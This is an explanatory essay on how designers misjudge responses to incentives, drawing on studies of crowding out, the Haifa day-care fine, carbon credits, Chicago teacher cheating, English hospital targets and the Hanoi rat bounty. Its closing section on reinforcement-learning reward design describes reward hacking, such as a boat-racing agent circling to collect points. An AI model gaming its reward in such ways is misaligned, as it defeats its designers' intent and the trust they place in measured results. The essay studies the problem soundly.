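Managers may misjudge what their staff want even before they consider a particular incentive scheme. Heath (1999), in *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships*, proposed that people generally think others care more than they themselves do about external rewards, such as pay and job security, and less about internal ones, such as learning. He called this the *extrinsic incentives bias*.

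He asked 74 business students at the University of Chicago to rank eight motives for themselves, and then to predict how three other groups had ranked the same motives on average. One group consisted of customer service representatives at a Citibank unit that took customers' calls, much like the help desk in the bonus example.

| Motive | Predicted rank for the representatives | Their actual rank |
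|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1 | 7 |
| Job security | 2 | 5 |
| Benefits | 3 | 4 |
| Praise from the manager | 4 | 8 |
| Feeling good about oneself | 5 | 6 |
| Developing skills | 6 | 1 |
| Accomplishing something worthwhile | 7 | 2 |
| Learning new things | 8 | 3 |

Only 22 percent of the students ranked an external reward first for themselves, but 85 percent expected the representatives to do so. Students could win $10 if their predictions for the three groups were accurate enough. About half thought they had won, but only 12 percent had. If they had assumed that everyone shared their own ranking, 62 percent would have won. Students with management experience showed the same bias as the rest.

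The bias persisted among people who knew each other. In a later study, Heath surveyed 25 managers and 29 representatives at the Citibank unit, who dealt with each other every day. Both groups overestimated how much their typical colleague cared about external rewards. The representatives even thought that a friend on their own team cared more about such rewards than they did. Managers, however, did not think this of an employee they had picked out as especially interested in the work itself; they saw no difference between that employee and themselves.

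Heath suggests that the difference arises because outsiders can see salaries and contracts much more easily than what someone learns or enjoys at work. In his account, the people who receive the salaries and contracts also get used to them. In another of his studies, students showed less of the bias when judging classmates whose previous jobs they themselves found appealing, as we would expect if people use their own reaction to a job to guess why others do it.

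These studies use a weak benchmark. Heath compared the predictions with what people said about their own motives, and those statements may be wrong. The key-pressing workers did more for a tenth of a cent per 100 points than for any of the encouraging messages, though few of them would probably have named such a sum as their motive. Heath also asked people how admirable they found each motive, and the bias remained when he adjusted for their answers. This makes it less likely that they merely had a low opinion of others, but it does not show that self-descriptions predict behaviour. The studies establish that people exaggerate the difference between their own stated motives and those of others, but not that a manager who believes money motivates her staff would get less work out of them.

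### Rewards that reduce later interest

A manager may correctly predict that a reward will increase effort and still overlook that it can reduce people's interest in the task, which psychologists call the *undermining effect*. In *People's naiveté about how extrinsic rewards influence intrinsic motivation*, Murayama, Kitagami and colleagues (2016) studied whether people anticipate this effect. According to the University of Reading, 62.5 percent of participants expected people who had been rewarded for playing a game to be more motivated to play it again, when in fact they were less motivated. Participants who got this wrong were also far more confident than those who got it right, so confidence may be a poor guide to whose prediction is correct.

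Laypeople in Murayama and colleagues' study tended to overlook the harm from a reward, whereas many of DellaVigna and Pope's experts expected harm that did not occur. But the experts forecast effort while a payment was on offer, and Murayama and colleagues asked about interest in playing again. A reward could increase effort and still reduce that interest. DellaVigna and Pope also acknowledge that their key-pressing task was so dull that workers had little interest to lose.

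### Why incentives can weaken other motives

Economists have usually assumed that an incentive doesn't change people's other reasons for acting. Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine “The Moral Sentiments”*, calls this the *separability* assumption. It allows a designer to estimate the effects of a fine and of conscience separately and add them up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each villager would cut down 8 trees a year if he cared only about himself, but cuts down 5 out of concern for his neighbours. A fine would reduce the number a purely selfish villager cuts from 8 to 6. A designer who assumes separability expects the villager's concern to still reduce his cutting by 3 trees, so she predicts that he will cut 3. If the fine weakens his concern so that it reduces his cutting by only 2, he cuts 4, and the fine helps less than she expected.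 If the fine removes that restraint entirely, he cuts 6, which is one more than he cut without the fine.

Bowles reviewed 41 experiments and found that incentives commonly affect people's ethical motives. In a few cases the incentive strengthened these motives, but in most it weakened them. He gives four reasons why this can happen.

An incentive can lead people to think that self-interest is the appropriate basis for a decision. Bowles thinks this happened when day-care centres in Haifa fined parents for collecting their children late. An incentive can also change what people want in the longer run. In an experiment by Falkinger and colleagues, a well-designed incentive greatly increased contributions to a shared fund, but after it ended, participants gave 26 percent less than others who had never experienced it. Where people enjoy an activity for its own sake, a payment can make them feel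 they are no longer acting by choice. People also infer things about whoever imposed an incentive, for example that she does not trust them or wants to profit at their expense.

Cardenas and colleagues observed a loss of restraint among people in rural Colombia who depended on forests for their living. Participants privately decided how heavily to use a shared resource. At first, their use was about halfway between what was best for themselves and what was best for the group. Members of some groups could then talk to each other, and they held back more. Other groups faced a limit and an expected fine too small to make obeying it profitable. They kept close to the limit for two rounds, but in the last three they acted almost entirely in their own interest. They gave up only a fifth as much income to protect the resource as people in the groups that talked.

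These measures compare participants' choices with the selfish optimum, which the fine had lowered. They show that participants stopped making sacrifices for the group, but not that they took more than before the fine.

Who imposes a penalty also seems to matter. In experiments where group members could pay to punish each other but could not benefit from doing so, people who had contributed little gave much more after being punished. Bowles thinks they felt shame, and that a penalty looks like exploitation when the person imposing it profits. A designer who knows only the size of a fine would therefore miss part of what determines how people respond.

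This does not always mean that designers should use smaller incentives. If a government wants a fixed share of the population to accept a vaccine, and payment works less well than expected, the government may have to pay more. In the village example, a designer who aims for 3 trees and overlooks the partial loss of conscience would set the fine too low.

### What principals choose

In most of these studies, the researchers imposed the incentive. In an experiment that Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published in 2006, one participant, the principal, decided whether to impose one on another, the agent. The agent chose how much to produce, at a cost to himself and to the principal's benefit. An entirely selfish agent would produce nothing. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a minimum amount or leave the choice to him. Falk and Kosfeld ran versions with a low, medium or high minimum.

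Bowles reports that agents produced less when principals imposed a minimum, although imposing one would always have been profitable if every agent were selfish. Principals who imposed the low minimum earned on average half as much as those who did not, and those who imposed the medium minimum earned a third less. The principal had no other decision to make, so the difference is good evidence that agents were reacting to the requirement itself. In interviews afterwards, most agents agreed that the minimum signalled distrust.

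Most principals seem to have foreseen this, and fewer than a third imposed the low or medium minimum. Those principals expected much less from agents than the others did, which may explain their choice even if they did think about how agents would react. Someone who believes that agents will produce nothing if left alone has nothing to lose by demanding a little. Her mistake is to underestimate what people do voluntarily, as Heath's students did when they assumed that others care mostly about money.

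Such a principal would also find it hard to learn from experience. More than half of the agents who faced a minimum produced only that amount, so a principal who imposed one would usually have seen the behaviour she expected. As in Jehiel's learning model, she could stay wrong about how agents behave without a minimum if she never tried going without one.

The people setting incentives chose less well in an experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach (2003). An investor sent money to a trustee and stated how much she wanted back. In one version, she could also threaten to fine him if he returned less. Two-thirds of these investors made the threat, but the third who declined earned 50 percent more.

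Investors also chose how much to send and how much to ask for, so the two groups' earnings might have differed even without the threat. But Fehr and Rockenbach compared investors who had sent similar amounts and found that trustees still returned the least under a threat. The threat reduced the amount returned by 8 percent when the investor asked for an equal split and by 38 percent when she asked for most of the gains. An investor who thinks of the fine only as a deterrent would not predict this difference.

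Bowles does not report how the investors expected the trustees to react, and their choice alone is weak evidence that they neglected that reaction, as a third experiment shows. Fehr and Gächter had Swiss students play employers and employees, with or without the option of explicit incentives. The incentives would have more than doubled the total gains if everyone had been selfish, but the total was much lower with incentives than without them. Yet employers who offered the contract that economic theory recommends made more than twice the profit they would have made by relying on trust, while their employees earned less than half as much. These employers saved more in wages than they lost through reduced effort, so they may well have predicted the lower effort correctly and accepted it.

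### People who respond too little

A designer can also overestimate how much people will adjust to a new rule, especially if she knows the rule well and they have many others to consider. In *Complex Tax Incentives*, Abeler and Jäger (2015) tested how existing rules affect the response to a new one. In their laboratory in Nottingham, 277 participants earned money by moving sliders on a screen to the correct position. Before each of three rounds, participants read the tax rules and committed to completing a certain number of sliders.

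Some participants faced two tax rules in the first round and others faced 22. In both groups, participants earned the most by choosing 58 sliders, and small departures from this number reduced earnings by the same amount. The best number was found by 34 percent of participants with two rules and 1.7 percent of those with 22. The second and third rounds each added one more tax or subsidy, identical for both groups, which moved the best choice to 42 or 25 sliders.

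When the same new rule arrived, participants with few rules changed their output by a median of 17 sliders, while those with many rules changed it by 12, about 30 percent less. In the group with many rules, about 9 percent of decisions did not change at all, compared with 1 of 160 in the other group. People who did not react decided much faster than the rest, so they had probably ignored the new rule rather than considered it and judged it unimportant.

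They were just as likely to ignore a large change as a small one. This fits poorly with models in which people ration their attention sensibly, which predict that larger changes attract more attention. It also means a designer cannot count on people noticing an incentive just because it is bigger.

Abeler and Jäger's experiment shows how large a designer's error would be if she tested a tax on people with few other rules to think about and expected the same response from people with many. It does not show that designers overlook the effect of complexity, because no one was asked to predict the participants' responses. The error would matter to an environment ministry, which would get a smaller reduction in pollution than it had planned, but a finance ministry might welcome taxpayers who do not change their behavior. The experiment also gave participants no feedback between rounds, so it mainly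 measures their first reaction. Real taxpayers have longer to learn or to pay for advice, though Abeler and Jäger cite field evidence that even experienced taxpayers often fail to respond in the best way.

### When people know the effects

A correct forecast improves a choice only if the person choosing cares about the effects. Marie, Trad and Strickland (2025), in *Laypeople have difficulty processing efficiency when assessing environmental policies*, studied what people consider besides effects. In six experiments with 2,759 French participants in total, they described policies along with their results, so participants didn't have to predict them.

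In one experiment, participants judged the decisions of two company directors. One cared deeply about the climate and cut his firm's carbon emissions by 10 percent at a cost of 100 million euros. The other cared only about profit and cut emissions by 80 percent while making 100 million euros. Participants found the first decision more commendable. This is not necessarily a mistake, because people who are asked how commendable a decision is may judge the director's character as well as the results.

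A second experiment avoided this problem by asking 1,105 participants how strongly they supported the policy. It also varied the motive behind the policy and its results separately. The weaker policy reduced French industry's emissions by 2 percent and cost 13 billion euros, while the stronger one reduced them by 80 percent and saved 13 billion euros. When no motive was mentioned, support fell by only about two points on a seven-point scale, from "clearly" for the stronger policy to "undecided" for the weaker one. When a minister was responsible, a well-meant weak policy scored 4.06 and a selfish strong one scored 5.04. When a company director was responsible, the gap was even smaller, with scores of 5.08 and 5.65.

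Marie and colleagues conclude that people are rather insensitive to how well a policy works, but their estimates allow a milder reading. The difference in results changed support more than twice as much as a selfish motive did, and ratings on a seven-point scale cannot change in proportion to a fortyfold difference in impact. Still, it is striking that people were undecided about a policy with a huge cost and almost no benefit, instead of opposed to it.

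These participants knew the outcome, so they cannot have neglected an indirect effect the way a designer can. But their answers bear on how prediction affects choice. In the voting experiments, different forecasts led to different votes, but people were voting on their own earnings. Citizens who judge a public policy may also reward good intentions, so a more accurate forecast might change their votes less. How a forecast is presented also matters. When Marie and colleagues added points of comparison and described a policy's impact and cost in words, in a final experiment with 800 participants, people paid more attention to how well the policy worked.

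## What happened under real fines, bounties and targets

Most field studies of real fines, bounties and targets establish how agents responded, but few establish what the designer had predicted. Researchers usually study these incentives after they have been introduced, when the designer may have forgotten her forecast or never have written one down. In an experiment, they can ask people what they expect before those people choose a rule. The lack of recorded forecasts affects, to varying degrees, five well-known cases: a fine for late parents in Haifa, carbon credits for destroying waste gas in Russia, school tests in Chicago, waiting-time targets in English hospitals, and a bounty on rats in colonial Hanoi.

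### Late parents in Haifa

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a field experiment in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres' contract with parents gave a closing time of 4 p.m. but no penalty for lateness, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. The researchers counted late pickups for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late, payable with the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. The other four introduced no fine. After twelve weeks, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

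| Average late pickups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

The six centres averaged 7.8 late pickups in the week before the fine, 6.5 in its first week and 17 three weeks later. The initial dip may be chance, but a manager who checked after the first week would have thought the fine was working.

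Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. The first is that the fine gave parents information. Before it, they did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and they may have feared that the centre would exclude their child. The small fine suggested that nothing worse would follow, and parents still knew this after the fine had gone. The second is that parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a favour they should not abuse, and now saw it as a service they could buy. The price was reasonable, since parents rarely came after half past four and half an hour of babysitting would have cost them between 7.50 and 10 shekels.

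Later accounts tend to give only the price explanation. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019), for example, say the study showed how a fine turned extra care into a commodity and crowded out parents' own motives. Gneezy and Rustichini wrote that they could not reject either explanation. They expected a large enough fine to work, and did not claim that fines generally backfire. They mentioned that many American day-care centres charge high late fees that rise with the length of the delay, and seem to have few late parents.

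The random assignment and the stable control group make it likely that the fine caused the increase, at least in these few centres. But the researchers counted late pickups, not the minutes of lateness, so we do not know how much longer teachers waited in total.

The case provides almost no evidence about a designer's foresight, because the researchers chose the fine. The managers agreed to take part in a study of fines in return for 500 shekels' worth of book coupons, and the paper does not report what they expected. Gneezy and Rustichini found that research on punishment in both law and psychology predicted a reduction in the penalised behaviour, and that the literature they reviewed had not considered an increase. A manager who expected a reduction would have made the same mistake as the experts. She might also have been content with the result, since the fines went to the owner and the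 teachers who stayed late got nothing extra.

### Credits for destroying a gas

The Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty, let companies earn tradable credits by reducing emissions. Projects in developing countries earned them through the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), and projects in Russia and other industrialised countries earned them through Joint Implementation. Companies could earn credits by, for example, destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22.

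Credits measure emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, factories could destroy the gas for less than €1 per credit, while the price of a CDM credit peaked above €24 in 2008. Suppose a tonne of waste gas earns 10,000 credits, and each credit costs €1 to earn and sells for €5. The factory then makes €40,000 from every tonne of waste, so it may do best by producing more. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) explains that, for some gases, the credits could be worth more than it cost to make the main product.

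Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, examined Russian plants that earned credits for destroying the industrial gases HFC-23 and sulfur hexafluoride (SF6). Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reported that the plants generated far more of these gases in 2013 than in 2008, when crediting began. Physics Today notes that output of the main product did not rise to match, so growing demand for refrigerant would not fully explain the increase in waste gas.

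The timing adds to the evidence. Three of the projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and raised gas production to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*.

The CDM also had safeguards. Its rules limited a plant's credits based on how much refrigerant and waste it had produced in the past, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. A limit based on past output also gives plants a reason to produce more while officials are setting the limit. The American research institute Resources for the Future found that some plants had increased production between 2001 and 2004, the years that determined their baseline, and later received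 too many credits. Other plants received too few, and Carbon Pulse reports that the two errors may have cancelled out across the scheme, which would make the CDM case less dramatic than the Russian one.

Part of the difference may come from who supervised the projects. Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate* reports that national governments regulated 97 percent of Joint Implementation projects themselves. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015), a wider assessment, estimated that about three-quarters of the credits probably did not represent additional reductions. Most of these credits had nothing to do with extra waste gas. Many projects, for example, were already under way before anyone thought of claiming credits.

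The response in Russia was clearly foreseeable, because the original project documents contained safeguards against it. It is much less clear what the officials who allowed the safeguards to be dropped expected. They may have failed to ask why the safeguards were there. But Russian companies earned money from the extra credits, while the harm to the climate fell on everyone, so a government that put its own industry first could have predicted the response and welcomed it. Schneider sat on the CDM's Executive Board when the Russian study appeared, a possible source of bias in his comparison of the two schemes, though he had also criticised the CDM.

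### Teachers who changed the answers

In 1996 the Chicago school district attached consequences to a standardized test. A school went on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its students reached national norms in reading, and the district could eventually close it and dismiss or reassign its staff. Students in the third, sixth and eighth grades also had to reach minimum scores to move up a grade.

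In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched the district's records for two signs that teachers and administrators had raised scores by cheating. The records included every answer that students in grades 3 to 8 gave between 1993 and 2000.

One sign was a class whose scores jumped in one year and then did badly in the next, as we would expect if the students had not really learned anything. If *r*₁ is the rank of the class's gain this year, from 0 to 1, and *r*₂ is the rank of the same students' gain next year, the measure is

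*r*₁² + (1 − *r*₂)²

A class whose gain is at the 95th percentile this year and the 10th next year scores 1.71. If next year's gain is average instead, as is more typical with a good teacher, the class scores 1.15.

The other sign was a strange pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry might fill in the same block of questions for half the class, or students might miss easy questions and get the hard ones right. Each sign can appear by chance, but in ordinary classes the two are only weakly related. Jacob and Levitt estimated this relationship from classes with unremarkable answers and used it to predict how many of the classes with the most suspicious answers would also have odd score changes by chance. The actual number was much higher, and they attributed the excess, about 4 to 5 percent of classrooms a year, to cheating.

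The true figure is probably higher. When the researchers changed six answers for half the students in a class to simulate cheating, their method detected fewer than 60 percent of the cases. It wrongly flagged only 2 percent of simulated classes in which an excellent teacher had achieved the same gain.

*Catching Cheating Teachers* describes in more detail a 2002 experiment in which the district let researchers check the method on real classrooms. A few weeks after the normal test, more than 100 classes took another one under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating.

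| Classes | Gain in reading on the normal test | Gain in reading on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gains, but normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| All classes in the district | 14.3 | No retest |

The suspected classes lost more than half of their gain within weeks, while classes with apparently good teachers kept theirs. Few studies of unintended effects measure the response this well.

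The evidence that the 1996 rules increased cheating is weaker but still good. Some teachers had cheated before the reform, when the results mattered less. After the reform, suspected cheating rose in low-scoring classes but did not change significantly in high-scoring ones, whose schools were in little danger. In a class one standard deviation below the mean, the two new policies raised the rate by roughly 0.4 and 0.65 percentage points. The average rate on any one test was 1.1 percent. Cheating was less common where it was harder, such as in mixed-grade classes whose students took different versions of the test.

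Levitt told Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* that neither side in the debate over high-stakes testing had raised the possibility that teachers would cheat outright. But Jacob and Levitt mention that Carol Perlman had already investigated cheating in Chicago in the mid-1980s. She examined 23 schools with suspicious signs, such as many erasures or unusually large orders for blank answer sheets. When these schools and 17 others took a controlled retest, the suspect schools did much worse. The district therefore had good reason to expect some cheating a decade before it raised the stakes.

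Even so, schools received the tests one or two weeks in advance, staff "cleaned" stray marks from the answer sheets, and third-grade teachers could test their own students. Jacob and Levitt think proper safeguards would have greatly reduced this cheating at fairly low cost. If Chicago's leaders neglected anything, it was probably test security. A better forecast might have led them to hire outside supervisors, but there is little reason to think it would have stopped them from holding schools to account. Several earlier studies had suggested that such policies raise achievement, and most classrooms showed no sign of cheating.

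### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001, the English health service published "star ratings", which reduced about 50 kinds of targets to a single score for each hospital or ambulance service. Managers with poor scores faced public embarrassment and a higher risk of dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this regime "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet planning.

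The reported results were impressive. In 2002, 23 percent of emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 percent did. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In the rest of the United Kingdom, which had no star ratings, the share waiting that long was 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

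Some of the improvement existed only in the records. Ambulances had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. If staff record times honestly, the number of calls should fall unevenly as response time increases, with no sudden drop at eight minutes. Some services instead had a spike just before eight minutes and hardly any calls just after it, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded slightly late arrivals as on time. Inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance services. The services also differed in the share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening, from fewer than 10 percent to more than 50 percent.

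Elsewhere, staff met the target by moving delays to where nobody measured them. Some emergency departments kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff could see them within four hours. Others brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while the government was measuring. At one major hospital, the eye clinic met its target for new patients by cancelling and postponing follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. This is a particularly harmful case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem, because the unmeasured task was the more urgent one.

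But waits did fall. In *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared changes in England with changes in Scotland, which had a similar health service without the targets. The size of the effect differed between published and unpublished data, but both showed a smaller share of English patients with long waits. According to the University of Bristol's *Do Waiting time targets work?*, shorter waits that the policy did not focus on fell too. This makes it less likely that hospitals merely moved patients from just above the limit to just below it.

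Surveys of emergency patients also suggest that waiting times really did improve, but by less than the official figures showed. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in the department rose from 69 percent in 2002/03 to 77 percent in 2004/05, when the official figure was 96 percent. Patients may misremember how long they waited, so gaming may not explain the whole 19-point gap.

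Bevan and Hood write that the government "chose to ignore" the problems of measurement and gaming, and they have good evidence that the government could have known about these problems. In 1958 the economist Alec Nove had described similar behaviour in Soviet industry, where some managers avoided beating their targets by much in case the next year's target rose. National auditors also reported in 2001 that nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.

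The evidence that ministers chose not to look for bad news is more circumstantial. Nobody systematically audited the data behind the ratings, although much of it came from the organisations being rated. Bevan and Hood suggest that a suspicious reader could see this as a "Nelson's eye" game, in which central government avoids looking for bad news, as Admiral Nelson did when he held a telescope to his blind eye. But ministers may simply have believed the good news.

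Family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours, and some practices responded by refusing to book appointments further ahead. When a voter raised this with the prime minister, Tony Blair, during the 2005 election campaign, he was apparently taken aback. He seems not to have anticipated the problem, or at least not to have heard about it. His government kept using targets after such problems became public. OHE's *You Don’t Always Get What You Want* describes how it cut the maximum wait for planned treatment from 12 months in 2003 to 9 months in 2004, 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008. The government had probably decided that the targets were worth their side effects.

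### Rats in Hanoi and cobras in Delhi

In 1902 the French colonial administration in Hanoi was fighting a rat infestation in the city's new sewers. The historian Michael Vann tells the story in *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003), which draws on French colonial records. The administration first paid teams of rat catchers and then offered everyone a small bounty for each rat. People had to hand in only the tail, so officials didn't have to dispose of the bodies. Before long, officials noticed live rats without tails. Catchers had cut off the tails and released the rats to breed and supply more tails. Inspectors also found people raising rats on the edge of the city, and the administration cancelled the bounty.

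People bred and released rats, but we don't know whether the bounty left Hanoi with more rats than before, because the number of tails measures only how much the city paid.

The response was foreseeable, because a tail shows that someone caught a rat, but not that the rat is dead or came from the sewers. The administration's decision to end the bounty suggests that it had expected something else, though it may have had other reasons, such as the cost.

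In the more famous story, set in Delhi, the British rulers offered a reward for dead cobras, and residents began to breed cobras to collect it. When the government found out and stopped paying, the breeders released the worthless snakes, which left the city with more cobras than at the start. The German economist Horst Siebert popularized the story with his book *Der Kobra-Effekt* (2001), and many writers now call any incentive that worsens the problem it is meant to solve a "cobra effect".

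Retellings of the Delhi snake bounty usually give no date, amount or official's name, and cite no document from the time. British authorities in India did pay rewards for killing venomous snakes, and someone may well have bred snakes to collect them. But this does not establish that people in Delhi bred snakes on a scale that mattered, or that they released enough to increase the population. The story can serve as a hypothetical illustration, like an invented help desk, but the rats of Hanoi are a better choice when a real example is needed.

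### How far the cases show neglect

The table applies the three conditions for neglect to each case.

| Case | Was the response foreseeable? | Did the designer predict something else? | Did the prediction drive the choice? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine in Haifa | Doubtful, since experts predicted less lateness | The managers' forecasts are unknown | No, the fine was part of a study | Not a case of neglect |
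| Waste gas in Russia | Yes, project documents had contained safeguards | Unknown | Unknown, as officials may have wanted the revenue | Neglect or self-interest |
| Tests in Chicago | Yes, the district had seen cheating in the 1980s | Unknown | Probably not for the tests, perhaps for the weak security | Possible neglect of security |
| Targets in England | Yes, from Soviet and British experience | Apparently for one target, unclear for the rest | Probably not, since ministers tightened the targets | Mostly an accepted cost |
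| Rat bounty in Hanoi | Yes, with a little thought | Probably | Probably | Likely neglect, on indirect evidence |
| Cobra bounty in Delhi | No reliable record | No reliable record | No reliable record | No basis for a judgement |

How good the evidence is about people's responses has little to do with how good it is about what the designers expected. Jacob and Levitt detected cheating carefully but did not try to find out what the school district's leaders had expected in 1996. The rat bounty comes closest to a case of designers failing to consider how people would respond, but nobody knows how many rats there were.

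A researcher could look for what the designers expected in budget forecasts, minutes or consultation responses.

### Why collections of failures mislead

Even if all six stories were well documented and showed neglect, we could not use them to estimate how common it is, because people retell failures more often than successes. A fine that slightly reduces lateness makes a dull story and might not be published. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 new rules backfire, and writers describe 40 percent of those but only 2 percent of the rest. A collection of cases would contain 20 failures and 19 other rules, so a reader might conclude that about half of all rules backfire, when the true share is 5 percent.

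The same selection happens within a case. Patients blinded by a delayed appointment are more memorable than a shorter queue for everyone else, so the English targets can appear in a list of failures even though they reduced long waits. People also simplify stories as they repeat them, leaving out the explanation about information in the Haifa case and the finding that errors in the CDM may have cancelled out in the carbon credit case.

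Hindsight causes a different error. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told some participants how a historical conflict had ended. They judged that ending more likely than participants who had not been told did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Similarly, people who have heard about the tailless rats will find it hard to imagine not having foreseen them.

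Before a rule starts, the designer has to consider many possible responses. Parents in Haifa might have come earlier, shared the trip with neighbours, complained to the owner or moved their children to another centre. If any of these had become common, it would now seem the obvious result of a fine. A designer could not have prepared for all of them, and Jacob and Levitt acknowledge that it may be impossible to anticipate every way of gaming a scheme.

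The Russian safeguards and Perlman's retests in Chicago show that someone had anticipated the response, so this error does not apply to them. Hindsight can also lead people to overlook earlier warnings, as when Levitt said that nobody had been worried about cheating.

### How often researchers find harm when they look

Systematic reviews are less exposed to selective retelling because reviewers search for every study that meets preset criteria, including studies with dull results. A 2021 Cochrane review by Diaconu and colleagues covered 59 studies of paying health workers and clinics for performance in low- and middle-income countries. Performance pay had mixed effects on how many services clinics delivered and may have improved the quality of those services. The reviewers concluded that it may cause few or no harmful distortions in services it does not reward, but they had low confidence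 in this conclusion, partly because few of the studies had looked for such distortions.

Far fewer harms were reported than the famous cases suggest, but this can mean either that harm is rare or that few people measured it. The English experience is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Bevan and Hood describe how evidence of gaming there came to light mostly by chance, through inquiries and anecdotes. In the studies that did examine it, the share of organisations that appeared to game their figures ranged from 7 percent, for deliberate misreporting of waiting lists, to 33 percent, for ambulance response times. However, English managers were threatened with dismissal, and performance pay for a rural clinic may put much less pressure on its staff to cheat.

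## How engineers and language models write reward functions

To train an AI system, an engineer can write a *reward function*, which gives the system a number for each state or action. Researchers can watch her write it and ask her to think aloud, whereas few ministers or managers record what they expect a rule to do. If the task is simple enough, researchers can also calculate which behaviour earns the most reward and compare it with the behaviour she wanted.

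### Why designers pay for progress

In *reinforcement learning*, an AI system learns by trial and error. At each step it takes an action and receives a reward. The training algorithm gradually changes the system's *policy*, its way of choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. If the rewards at successive steps are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the algorithm tries to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

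The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward ten steps away keeps about 90 percent of its value if γ is 0.99, but about 11 percent if γ is 0.8.

The reward that best matches the designer's goal is often *sparse*, for example 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. An untrained system may rarely complete the task by chance, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often replace the goal with a denser proxy that also rewards progress along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*.

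*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an AI system that learned to steer a boat in the video game Coast Runners. Its designers wanted it to finish the race quickly, but they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. The system steered the boat in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. This is *reward hacking*, in which an AI system gets a high reward in a way its designers did not want.

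A designer can reward progress without rewarding an agent for going in circles. She gives each state a value Φ, such as nearness to the finish of a race, and at every step adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, a boat that returns to its starting point loses exactly as much of this added reward as it gained. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, a guarantee that designers don't have when they add rewards by intuition.

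### A correct ranking that rewards the wrong behaviour

Suppose an agent has ten steps and starts next to some water, three steps away from food. The designer wants it to eat, so she ranks eating first and gives it a reward of 1 per step. She ranks waiting by the water second and gives it 0.8 per step, and she gives walking between the two 0.

| Behaviour | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Wait by the water | 10 steps at 0.8 | 8 |
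| Walk to the food and eat | 3 steps at 0, then 7 steps at 1 | 7 |

She ranked the three states correctly, but an agent that maximises its total reward will stay by the water and never eat. She chose the numbers to rate how good each state was, whereas the algorithm adds them up over time. A reward of 0.6 for waiting would have kept the same ranking and led the agent to the food, because the reward for waiting would then total only 6.

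Whether 0.8 is too high depends on facts that do not appear in the reward function. With more than 15 steps, or with the food only one step away, walking to the food would earn more reward than waiting. In a task without a time limit, the answer depends on the discount factor, γ. Walking three steps multiplies the value of all later meals by γ³, so the agent goes to the food only if γ³ is greater than 0.8. This holds when γ is 0.99 but not when it is 0.9. The designer could therefore test her reward function, see the agent eat, and later break the function by changing a setting that seems unrelated to food.

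### Reward functions that work with only one algorithm

Research on how practitioners make mistakes in reward design largely began with Booth, Knox and colleagues' *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They surveyed 24 people who had recently designed a reward function. Of these, 22 had refined it by trial and error, and seven had seen a system exploit a loophole and changed the reward to close it.

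Their test task, Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps, and at each step it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry whenever it did not eat in the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only if it is not thirsty. After drinking, it has a 10 percent chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. The goal is to be hungry for as few steps as possible, so a good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty, and goes back to the water.

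The designer chooses one reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. To reward only the true goal, she would give 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise.

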